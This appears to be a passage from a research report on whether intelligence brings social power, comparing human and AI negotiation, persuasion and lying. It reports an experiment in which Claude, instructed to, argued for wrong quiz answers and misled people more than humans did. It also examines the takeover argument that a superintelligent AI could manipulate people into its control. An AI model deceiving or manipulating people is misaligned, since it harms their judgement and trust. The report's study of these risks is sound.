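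The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, according to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Some ran on Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and others on Haiku, a smaller and cheaper one. Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $22, so each difference was roughly 12%. Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

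So the more capable model did better on price, where intelligence had made almost no difference among Barry and Friedman's students. The two results are compatible, since the ability gap between Opus and Haiku is probably much wider than the gap between two students at the same business school, and a small model may make mistakes that hardly any student would, such as forgetting its own limit. The models may also differ in how aggressively they bargain, which depends on post-training as well as capability.

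Training aimed at bargaining can matter more than general capability. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a medium-sized model, with 30 billion parameters, by rewarding it according to the economic result of each negotiation. The model began as a naive bargainer and went through four phases, ending with sophisticated persuasion. In new negotiations, its share of the available gain was more than double that of much larger general models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It also held out against hostile opponents, while general models often did very badly against them.

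General models may lose such contests because developers train them to be helpful and accommodating. Barry and Friedman found that agreeable people tend to answer an extreme opening offer with a counteroffer that is too close to it. If general models have the same problem, the extra training may have helped more by teaching the model not to give way than by improving its reasoning. This would also fit the opposite result in the bargaining experiment described earlier, where the general model GPT-5.5 beat small specialists. Some of those tasks required settling several issues at once, and intelligence seems to help people most in finding trades between issues.

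In nearly all these experiments, the opponent was another model. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), in which five leading models negotiated with one another over the price of consumer goods, warns that people may bargain quite differently. A person may lie about a rival offer, take offence, or walk away from a profitable deal out of pride.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against people, using realistic cases adapted from negotiation courses at an elite business school. Students trained in negotiation played against one another and against AI, and a leading AI agent did as well as the students or better. Zhu and colleagues also added software around the models to help them reason about what the two sides were trying to achieve together. It helped weaker models a great deal but the strongest ones only a little, which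 suggests that the strongest were already doing much of this reasoning on their own.

Trained students are a respectable standard, but they are not experienced diplomats or dealmakers, and they have less to lose in a classroom case. There may also be little room to do much better than a good human. Two people who find the best trade over the date and the furniture reach 160 points, which is the highest total anyone, including a machine, could achieve given what the two people want.

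An AI could still take a larger share of the total, and its human opponents might not notice. In Anthropic's marketplace, the people whose agents ran on Haiku got worse deals without realising it.

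## What makes a good persuader?

A persuader has to change what another person believes or wants, whereas a negotiator can win someone over by improving the offer. Salespeople persuade for a living, and intelligence seems to help them surprisingly little. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Predictors of Job Performance for Salespeople* (Vinchur, Schippmann and colleagues, 1998) found that general mental ability correlated at 0.40 with supervisors' ratings of salespeople but at only 0.04 with their sales.

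Luck affects sales figures, which weakens correlations, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the drive to achieve correlated more strongly with sales (0.41) than with ratings (0.25). Business Psychology's *Latest Findings* suggests that clever salespeople may help their colleagues to sell, which would raise their ratings but not their own sales. They may also be better at impressing supervisors than customers. *Reclaiming the contingent nature of the determinants of salesperson performance* (2024), a newer meta-analysis, confirms that how researchers measure performance significantly affects what seems to predict it.

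Intelligence may help only those salespeople who are also good with people. Verbeke, Belschak and colleagues (2008), in *When Intelligence is (Dys)Functional for Achieving Sales Performance*, tested 171 people who sold advertising for one Dutch company and 107 salespeople from 31 Dutch firms. Overall, mental ability correlated with performance at −0.16 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. But among people who rated their own social competence one standard deviation above average, an extra standard deviation of mental ability was associated with performance about 0.2 standard deviations better, while among those who rated it one standard deviation below average, performance was 0.25 to 0.3 standard deviations worse.

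The worst performers were therefore clever people with poor social skills. Verbeke and colleagues think such people may give customers explanations that they can't follow and that embarrass them. The evidence for this is thin, because the combination of ability and social competence explained only another 2% of the variance in the first group and 7% in the second, and someone who claims to "deal effectively with people" may be wrong.

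### How much do human persuaders differ?

An experiment can measure persuasion better than sales figures can, because researchers can assign people to persuaders at random. The most thorough example, mentioned near the start of this report, is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that tried to win them over, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

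The researchers recruited 132 ordinary people online as persuaders and found another 87 persuaders through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Everyone except the ordinary people competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were leading models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and were told to argue from facts and evidence.

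| Persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13–14, depending on which experiments are combined |

The tournament winners moved people 2.5 points further than ordinary people did, but talent probably explains only part of this. Within each group, persuaders' effects had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. If ordinary people differ no more than that, perfectly selecting the best tenth would raise the average by only about 1.2 points. Much of the rest may have come from practice, since each winner had held about 13 conversations during the tournament, or from the bonuses they earned for good results.

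The canvassers, who had held thousands of conversations in their careers, were only 2.2 points ahead of ordinary people. This seems to be about the same advantage that the tournament winners had. But canvassers usually work face to face, and a friendly voice doesn't help in a typed chat, so the experiment tested both how skilled they were and whether their skill would transfer to text. The debaters' lead of 3.6 points is harder to interpret because they had years of competition, time to prepare and their own choice of topics.

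Coaching gave the debaters accurate feedback, which people who influence others for a living rarely get. Over eight hours, 43 of them used a tool that showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point. They could also practise against the AI. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but in the researchers' direct comparison they were only 1.0 point more persuasive than before. This gain is slightly smaller than the table suggests and could be due to chance.

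No individual matched the AI. The best, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points.

Persuaders differ so little in how far they move people that intelligence can explain only small differences between them. Even if intelligence alone determined who was most persuasive within a group, someone two standard deviations more intelligent than average would move people only 1.4 points further. But the AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, more than six times the standard deviation among people, so much more was possible in this kind of persuasion than the best humans achieved. A study of human persuaders alone might have missed this, because their similar results could suggest that they were all close to the limit.

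### Why did the AI win?

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and were ready in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To see how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about 55 words at a time and wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

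The restricted AI also seemed less informative. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it made more claims that someone could check, such as what a policy would cost. It made about 37 in a typical conversation at full speed and about 12 under the restrictions. Across 13 sets of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variance in average persuasiveness. Conversations were no more persuasive when human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or careful listening than when they said they had relied on facts.

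The 89% is based on averages for 13 groups, and groups that made more claims may have differed in other ways too. The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to 1.6 extra claims, so they must have made only four or five per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive, which fits the explanation badly. When the researchers analysed all the conversations together, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, though this could be due to chance. People may therefore choose or express their points better than AI, but persuade less overall because they make so few.

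It isn't clear why more claims are more persuasive. Each might add a little, a long list might simply look like a strong case, or different people may find different facts convincing. Suppose only one of 40 relevant facts would persuade a particular person. A persuader who mentions five at random has a 12.5% chance of including it, while one who mentions 37 has a 92.5% chance. A persuader who was very good at reading people might need only one or two. If the AI succeeds by mentioning most of the facts, it is succeeding without this skill, which we would expect a good persuader to have.

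The AI's lead would probably be smaller in speech. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including time to think. People can comfortably speak about 150, and listeners would struggle to follow an AI that spoke much faster. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that AI can persuade people by voice, but that test had only 24 participants and no human persuaders for comparison.

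Formal debates also usually limit how much each side can say. *This House Debates AI* (2026) reports that a language model won 51.2% of its Oxford-style debates against human experts and ranked sixth out of 21 debaters. Raters found the model clearer and more confident than the humans, but they rated its evidence no better.

### Did the AI change what people did, and did the effects last?

Participants lose nothing by changing a rating, so in the fourth experiment the persuaders asked them for money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI mostly gave people concrete facts about what their money would achieve. The result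 shows that the AI can influence actions as well as opinions, but Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably still object that donating cost people very little.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their donations. A developer who rewarded a model for changing people's opinions, as measured right after each conversation, would mostly be rewarding temporary changes.

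The results may not apply to most everyday persuasion. The researchers paid people to talk to a stranger, and outside an experiment many would leave the conversation after the first 294-word message. A friend or a doctor also starts with trust that a stranger doesn't have. Experienced salespeople and politicians might have done better than the canvassers and debaters.

### Are more capable models more persuasive?

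*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compares a much wider range of models, from very small ones to the leading models of early 2025. The researchers gave some models of different sizes the same post-training, so that size would be the main difference between them. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pre-training made these models about 1.8 points more persuasive. The largest used about 5,000 times as much as the smallest, which corresponds to a difference of nearly 7 points.

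Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size made no clear difference to persuasiveness. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, dated about eight months apart and thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimate that 100 times the computing power of the leading models would add only 3.2 points. They conclude that post-training and instructions matter more than size.

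That is a reasonable conclusion about leading models, but it doesn't show that general capability is unimportant. The leading models were all large, so their narrow range of sizes may have hidden an effect of size. Post-training can also improve many abilities at once, so the newer GPT-4o may have been more persuasive partly because it was more capable in general.

The researchers also tried to train models specifically for persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference. A reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, worked better. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive, and one small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.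 But the companies' own models gained only 0.6 points on average. The method only chose between replies that a model could already write, so training the model itself to earn higher predictions might achieve more.

Simple instructions had a larger effect on the best models. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its average persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Giving it information about the person, such as their politics and the reasons for their view, added less than half a point.

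These results count against the claim that AI needs a huge amount of practice on people before it can persuade them well. The models that beat the debaters were general-purpose models given a suitable instruction. Still, they had some help from human data. Their developers had probably trained them on people's ratings of their answers, and the researchers knew which instruction to use because they had tested eight on thousands of people.

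If general capability were all that mattered, the models that did best on other tests should also be the most persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) partly tested this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In two experiments with 19,145 people, they compared seven leading models on two American issues, the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. The table shows the second experiment's results as the percentage-point increase, relative to a control group, in the share of people who took the AI's side.

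| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

With both instructions combined, Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least. The margins of error overlap, but in the first experiment an earlier Claude model also came first, while Grok came last on one issue and second to last on the other. Yet when Grok 4 came out, it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, about twice what OpenAI's o3 had scored three months earlier. Four models at a time are too few to estimate a correlation, but Grok's results suggest that a model can do very well on difficult exams without being especially persuasive.

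Telling GPT-5 to use facts nearly halved its effect, which counts against the idea that more facts always help. Chen and colleagues also found that people who heard more sources and numbers didn't change their minds any more than others. People changed their minds most when the AI urged them to do something, such as sign a petition, but an AI may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already seems convinced. The lack of a link with sources and numbers is easier to reconcile with Hackenburg and colleagues' results, because the AI typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation. Most people had probably heard plenty of facts already, and a few more may have made little difference.

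### Is quick recall of facts a kind of intelligence?

If AI persuades mainly by producing relevant facts quickly, we can describe its advantage as general intelligence, as expertise, or as neither.

The AI was more persuasive than people on all ten proposals and better at raising money for charity, which suggests that general intelligence helps with persuasion. It also had to find facts relevant to what the other person had just written. In the study of 19 models, a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from it, perhaps because the model could respond to objections, though the conversation also had room for more facts. Using acquired knowledge is also a form of intelligence, known as crystallised ability in Carroll's hierarchy.

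On the other hand, a chess master's quick recall of good moves counts as expertise, because it depends on knowledge of one field. The AI may have read more about immigration, taxes and hospitals than any debater. It could then be an expert in many fields without having any single ability that explains its skill in all of them. A good test would be a debate about an invented town, with both sides given only the same short briefing. If the AI still won at full speed, its knowledge of facts couldn't be the reason.

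The restricted AI is the best evidence that the advantage is neither intelligence nor knowledge. Making it write less and wait longer reduced neither, yet it lost its lead over the coached debaters. The debaters probably spent most of their delay typing, so the AI's faster replies are weak evidence of greater intelligence, even if *g* reflects mental speed. At 40 words a minute, a common typing speed, their 54 words would take 81 of the 95 seconds. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't insert text they had prepared.

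Speed explains why the AI outperformed the coached debaters, but even with short, slow replies it changed people's views about twice as much as ordinary people did, and it matched champions who had spent about 16 hours on research. This required both relevant knowledge and the ability to apply it to a particular person's objections. We could call this crystallised intelligence or expertise in very many fields. Either way, the models seem to have got most of it from general training rather than from practice at persuading people.

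## What makes a good liar or lie detector?

A liar tries to make someone believe something the liar thinks is false, often while that person is watching for signs of dishonesty. Being able to do this is different from being willing to, since a brilliant poker player may never lie away from the table and a compulsive liar may fool nobody. Spotting lies is a separate skill, which someone could have without being able to lie well.

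### Why are people so bad at spotting lies?

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies of 24,483 people who judged, without training or equipment, whether others were lying. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

People who deal with liars for a living don't seem to be better at spotting lies. *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) reports that in earlier research, none of age, education, sex or occupation consistently predicted this skill. Police officers, for example, did about as well as students.

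The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman claimed that a few people, whom they called wizards, detect lies far better than chance. But if researchers test enough people, some will get very high scores by luck. Suppose 1,000 people who are each right 54% of the time judge 20 statements. About 15 of them will get at least 16 right, and a researcher who tested them only once might take them for wizards. If those 15 took a second test, the chance that any of them would do as well again is about one in five.

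Retesting is therefore essential. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008) set out to retest any experts he found. He showed students and law enforcement staff videos of paroled felons, and identified two experts, both correctional officers, who were more than 80% accurate in the first test. So a few people may be this good, at least with the kind of speaker they deal with at work.

Vrij, Granhag and Porter point out in *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Nonverbal and Verbal Lie Detection* that most people get too little feedback to learn to detect lies. A customs officer who waves a smuggler through will probably never hear about the mistake. Professionals also learn the wrong signs, partly because police manuals teach them to look for nervousness. Honest people are often nervous too, especially if they fear that nobody will believe them.

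Accurate feedback can help people detect lies, but perhaps only lies of one kind. For *Producing deception detection expertise* (2015), Blair, Levine and Vasquez had 19 students watch videos of people saying whether they had cheated in an exam. After each video, the students learned whether the person had told the truth. Over five sets of videos, their accuracy rose from about 69% to 89%. In the sixth set, people said whether they had committed a mock robbery, and accuracy fell to 46%. The students seem to have learned what people sound like when they lie about cheating in an exam, and this did not help them with lies about a robbery, much as SF's training with digits did not improve his memory for letters.

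Poor feedback only partly explains why people are bad at detecting lies. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compares two possible reasons for low accuracy, that people look for the wrong signs or that liars give few useful ones, and finds that the second matters more. If liars behave almost exactly like honest people, feedback can't improve accuracy much.

A good questioner can make liars easier to catch. Vrij and colleagues recommend asking questions that a liar won't have prepared for, or asking for the story in reverse order, which is harder for someone who has made it up. An investigator should also withhold any evidence at first. If a camera filmed a suspect in a shop, the investigator can ask the suspect to describe the whole day, and only then mention the footage. A thief may deny having been near the shop, while an innocent customer has no reason to. These methods depend on planning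 and on knowing the facts of the case, so general ability may help with them more than with reading faces.

People also make poor use of information unrelated to faces or voices. In *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, people lied in some rounds and judged whether others were lying. A statistical model told lies from truths much better than they did. If it had mistaken lies for truths and truths for lies equally often, it would have been right about 76% of the time. People seemed to judge others partly by themselves, and those who lied more were more suspicious. It is therefore possible to detect lies better than people ordinarily do, at least where a detector can work out how likely a claim is to be true.

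### Are good liars also good lie detectors?

A good liar might be someone whose lies sound like their truths, or someone people believe no matter what they say. Suppose listeners believe Ana 80% of the time and Ben 40% of the time, whether or not they are telling the truth. Listeners can't tell either person's lies from their truths, but they believe Ana's lies twice as often. Researchers would say that the two are equally hard to detect but Ana is more credible. According to a meta-analysis that Wright and colleagues cite, people differ most in credibility, less in how detectable their lies are, and less still in how well they spot lies.

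In an experiment that Wright, Berry and Bird (2013) review in *Deceptively simple*, people who were better at spotting lies also told lies that were harder to spot. The 51 participants sat in small groups and took turns to speak for about 20 seconds on topics such as whether to ban smoking in public places. Speakers followed a card instructing them to give either their real opinion or the opposite, and the others judged whether it was a lie. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50. The correlation between the two skills was 0.35, and it was 0.47 when the researchers repeated the experiment with 75 people.

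These correlations are surprisingly high given how much luck affects such scores. The judges' accuracy in the first experiment had a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. Each judged only about 40 or 80 statements, so luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points. That much luck usually weakens a correlation, so either the two skills are very closely related or these small studies exaggerate the link. Two earlier studies, in which liars and judges didn't meet, found no link.

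In the first experiment, people who were good at spotting lies were no more likely than others to be believed overall.

Wright and colleagues think practice may explain why some people lie better. In the second experiment, those who considered lying more acceptable told lies that were slightly harder to detect (a correlation of about 0.25), perhaps because they had lied more often. The researchers found little support for another explanation, that these people felt less guilty about lying. People who scored higher on tests of narcissism, psychopathy or approval of manipulating others weren't better liars, despite the reputation of people with these traits as gifted liars.

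The results also count against biologist Robert Trivers's theory that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. People who were more prone to self-deception were less credible, and less confident when they lied.

In short statements like these, ordinary people's lies are already almost undetectable. The judges were right 54% of the time in the first experiment and 51% in the second, and a speaker whose lies were indistinguishable from their truths would lower that only to 50%. People have much more room to improve in credibility, and probably in deceptions that last for months, where the liar has to remember every false detail and the victim has time to check them.

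### Are intelligent people better liars?

In the first of the group experiments, IQ had no clear relation to skill at lying or at spotting lies. But only 31 people took the IQ test, and a study that small would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more often than not. There are good reasons to expect intelligence to help, since a liar has to invent a plausible story, hold back the truth and remember what they have already said.

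A much larger study found a small effect. Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023), in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, tested 400 people in Poland on topics that divide opinion, such as abortion and whether Robert Lewandowski is the country's best footballer. Each person gave their real view on one topic and argued against it, once in speech and once in writing. Three people then read each statement, using transcripts for the spoken ones, and decided whether it was true. Scores on Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles described earlier, explained about 3% of the variance in how credible the spoken lies were, a correlation of about 0.17.

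Working memory, verbal fluency and skill at switching between tasks did not improve the prediction, although most of them are important in theories of lying.

Intelligence did not clearly help with written lies, but its estimated effect was more than half as large as for spoken lies, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, it may be because, as Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues think, writers had time to plan and edit, whereas speakers had to start at once. It is also unclear whether the more intelligent speakers were better at lying in particular. The statements that convinced readers were nearly 60% longer than those they doubted, so people who can talk at length about anything may also be more credible when telling the truth.

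Intelligence seems to matter more when lying means giving the right answers. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, Geiger, Bärwaldt and Wilhelm (2021) asked 134 people to fake questionnaires. In some tests they pretended to be ideal applicants for jobs such as software developer or security guard, and in others they pretended to have depression or an illness with physical symptoms, while avoiding answers that would suggest a different condition. They scored higher the closer their answers came to the ideal set.

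Skill at faking correlated at 0.54 with general ability and at 0.58 with skill at recognising emotions in faces. The researchers measured general ability with tests of working memory, and the second correlation fell to 0.28 after they controlled for it. These correlations are far higher than any in the Polish study, though they are between estimated factors, and actual test scores would correlate less strongly. Someone faking a questionnaire has to work out what an employer or doctor is looking for, which is a reasoning problem, but doesn't have to win anyone's trust.

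Intelligence may also affect how often people lie. According to one theory, people lie when it seems the easiest way out of an awkward situation, and inventing a lie should be easier for clever people. *More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive* cites a study in which more intelligent three-year-old girls deceived more often, according to their mothers, who could report only the lies they noticed. The paper's own main finding was about extraverts. Even if clever people lie more often, their lies may not be more convincing.

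### Can AI deceive people better than people can?

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in an online quiz. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The rest chatted with a partner who had secret instructions for each question to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew the partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

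| | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 78% | 62% |
| Claude | 82% | 55% |

People who worked alone got 70% right. Claude's false arguments lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, nearly twice as much as the human partners' did. Claude's lead over the human partners was smaller when it argued for the truth, perhaps because people who already get 70% right have less room to improve than to get worse.

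In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 also misled people more often than humans did, but it was not clearly better at leading them to the right answer. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment.

Both models are from 2024 and are far less capable than today's best. The human partners were ordinary people recruited online, not con artists.

Claude may have won for much the same reason that AI beat the debaters in the persuasion experiments, since it wrote about 70 words per question while the human partners wrote about 14. Claude also used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "totally", and persuaders who used more of them were more successful. But Liu and colleagues didn't tell anyone how certain to sound, so something else about those persuaders may explain their success.

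Lying is also easier in some ways by text than in speech. In the group experiments, people took a second or two longer to start speaking before lying, and those who hesitated less were harder to catch. A quiz taker reading Claude's messages had no face or voice to judge. People who deceive by text have the same advantage, so it doesn't explain why Claude did better than the human partners.

Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human partners, but the gap narrowed by about a point with each question. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers saw through one of its lies and stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer, they followed Claude 61% of the time, down from 73% before. When the same thing happened with human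 partners, people followed them almost as often as before.

It isn't clear why people were more forgiving of humans. A long, confident argument for something obviously false may be more memorable than a short one, or quiz takers may have noticed how repetitive Claude's style was. Either way, an experiment with a single question would have exaggerated how well Claude could deceive someone over a longer period. But the quiz also made deception harder than it usually is, because Claude had to lie on randomly chosen questions. A liar who could choose would tell the truth on easy questions and lie only on those where nobody could detect it.

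### Would a more capable model lie more?

The quiz measured Claude's ability to deceive, not its willingness, because the researchers had told it what to argue for. A model that refused to argue for wrong answers would have deceived nobody, however skilled it was, so a low score on a test of deception is weak evidence that a model can't deceive. Because ability and willingness are separate, training can make a model more honest without making it less able to deceive. A more capable model could therefore be more or less honest than its predecessor, depending on how its developer trained it.

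The quiz also didn't test whether models can spot lies. Hidden-role games could test both skills at once. In Werewolf, for example, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify and vote them out. Every player has a reason to lie or to look for liars, and the game's records show who was lying. If the models that do best as werewolves are also the best at catching werewolves, the two skills are correlated in models, as they were in Wright and colleagues' groups.

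Wins alone could be misleading, because they depend on the opponents. If a new generation of models improved as much at lying as at spotting lies, the werewolves might win as often as before. To see the improvement, researchers would have to test each new model against the same set of older ones. As with tests of persuasion, they would also have to compare models of similar age.

Such games also make deception easy to practice, because models can play them against one another, as in the murder mysteries that Cai and colleagues used. But lies that work on other models may not work on people. A person may spot a contradiction that a model would miss, or grow suspicious of a style that seems normal to a model.

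## Does greater intelligence bring greater power over people?

Some writers fear that an AI much more intelligent than people could outmanoeuvre and manipulate them until it controlled them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had made a similar argument earlier. The argument depends on five premises.

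1. Developers will build an AI whose general intelligence far exceeds any person's.
2. Strategy and social manipulation are mental skills, as mathematics is.
3. A mind with far greater general intelligence is far better at every mental skill, or can soon become so.
4. It is possible to be far better at strategy and manipulation than the best humans are.
5. Whoever is far better at them can gain power over everyone else.

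Yudkowsky argues that social skills are mental skills because they reside in the brain, and he jokes that few company bosses are chimpanzees. But playing the violin also depends on the brain, and nobody can do it just by being clever. The claim that general intelligence brings a particular skill therefore has to be defended for each skill, and the evidence on practice and transfer gives reasons to doubt it.

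Bostrom partly avoids this problem. He thought an AI good enough at improving AI could give itself whatever other abilities it lacked, so skill at mathematics wouldn't have to carry over to manipulation. The AI would still need some way to learn how people react.

### Are the most powerful people the cleverest?

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in May 2026 that power has little to do with cleverness. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many situations, roughly Legg and Hutter's definition, Stalin may have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, since physicists don't run the world. Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. For example, an American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider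 the government legitimate.

Researchers can study this question with Swedish military records, because for decades nearly every Swedish man took an intelligence test at about 18. Psychologists also interviewed the men and rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the records of 1.3 million men to their later careers. About 26,000 of the men became chief executives.

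The median head of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of men on the intelligence test, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. The psychologists had rated him above 92% of men, and he was taller than 74%. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5% for intelligence.

Patel guessed that extreme power might correlate even less with intelligence than with height. Among these men, intelligence was more than twice as strong a predictor of who would run a company as height was, though the psychologists' rating was nearly twice as strong a predictor as intelligence. Still, an extra ten centimetres of height was associated with about the same advantage as nine IQ points.

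About one man in 9,000 ran a large company, and the median IQ of these men was 114. If intelligence and whatever takes people to the top both follow a bell curve, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.24 between them. The men took the test before they had any leadership experience, so practice on the job can't explain the correlation. But for every chief executive of a large company, there were more than 100 managers who had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive and never ran a large company during the study. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits may be necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient.

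Politicians are similar. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests, which are scored from 1 to 9 with an average of about 5.

| | Intelligence | Leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Economists at universities | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
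| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |

Politicians also scored well above their own brothers, so they didn't owe their positions only to their families. But doctors and economists, who have much less power, scored higher still. Mayors scored slightly lower than members of parliament, though Swedes commonly see mayors as more influential. Some of the gap in leadership scores may also reflect intelligence, because the psychologists saw each man's test results before they interviewed him.

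*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for range restriction. The correlation was stronger when researchers asked how intelligent a leader seemed than when they used a written test. People may prefer to follow someone who seems clever, or they may assume that anyone in charge is clever.

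Intelligence may matter even less at the very top. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* describes a study of 59,387 Swedish men in which the link between intelligence and earnings disappeared among the highest earners. Adams and colleagues, however, found that chief executives' pay rose steadily with all three traits, although the traits explained only about a tenth of the pay gap between heads of large companies and everyone else.

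So intelligence helps people gain power, but not very much. If the correlation of 0.24 applied to an AI ten standard deviations above the average person in general ability, we would expect the AI to be 2.4 standard deviations above average in whatever takes people to the top. That would put it ahead of about 99% of people, but below the roughly 3.7 standard deviations required to run a large Swedish company.

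This calculation assumes that the relation stays the same far beyond the range of human intelligence, and nobody knows whether it does. Bostrom suggested comparing the gap between a superintelligent AI and people to the gap between an average person and a beetle, rather than the gap between a genius and an average person. We can learn little about gaps that large from differences between people. If we measured people and chimpanzees together, intelligence and power would correlate very strongly. But people also have language and can build on what earlier generations learned, and a person alone in a forest has little power over a troop of chimpanzees, so the correlation wouldn't show what intelligence does on its own.

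### Are people already close to the limit?

Even if intelligence helps, there may be little room left to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned this way in their predictions about geopolitical forecasting and about persuading people to act against their own interest. The forecasting prediction is easier to check.

The writer Scott Alexander objected that human evolution never favoured accurate forecasting, so we have no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that they meant trained people with good tools, not human biology. They don't think the limit is fixed, since better polls make elections easier to predict. They argued that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward enormous amounts of calculation, so a skilled team with simple software can get almost everything out of the available data.

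By mid-2026 the best AI forecasters had nearly caught up. These are language models with added software that guides them through a long research process. Metaculus, a forecasting website, scores people and models on the same scale. The table gives approximate scores, some of them guesses, from *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, which Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in August.

| Forecaster | Score |
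|---|---|
| Someone who answers 50% to everything | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best AI model without added software | 20 |
| Combined forecast of Metaculus users | 25 |
| Best AI with added software | 30 |
| Professional human forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team in ideal conditions | 40–50 |
| Perfect forecaster | 100 |

Competitions had similar results. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July) that people took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup and an AI came third. The Cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot. An AI beat every human in a separate finance tournament. Alexander judged that the best people and the best AIs were too close to tell apart, with AI perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere.

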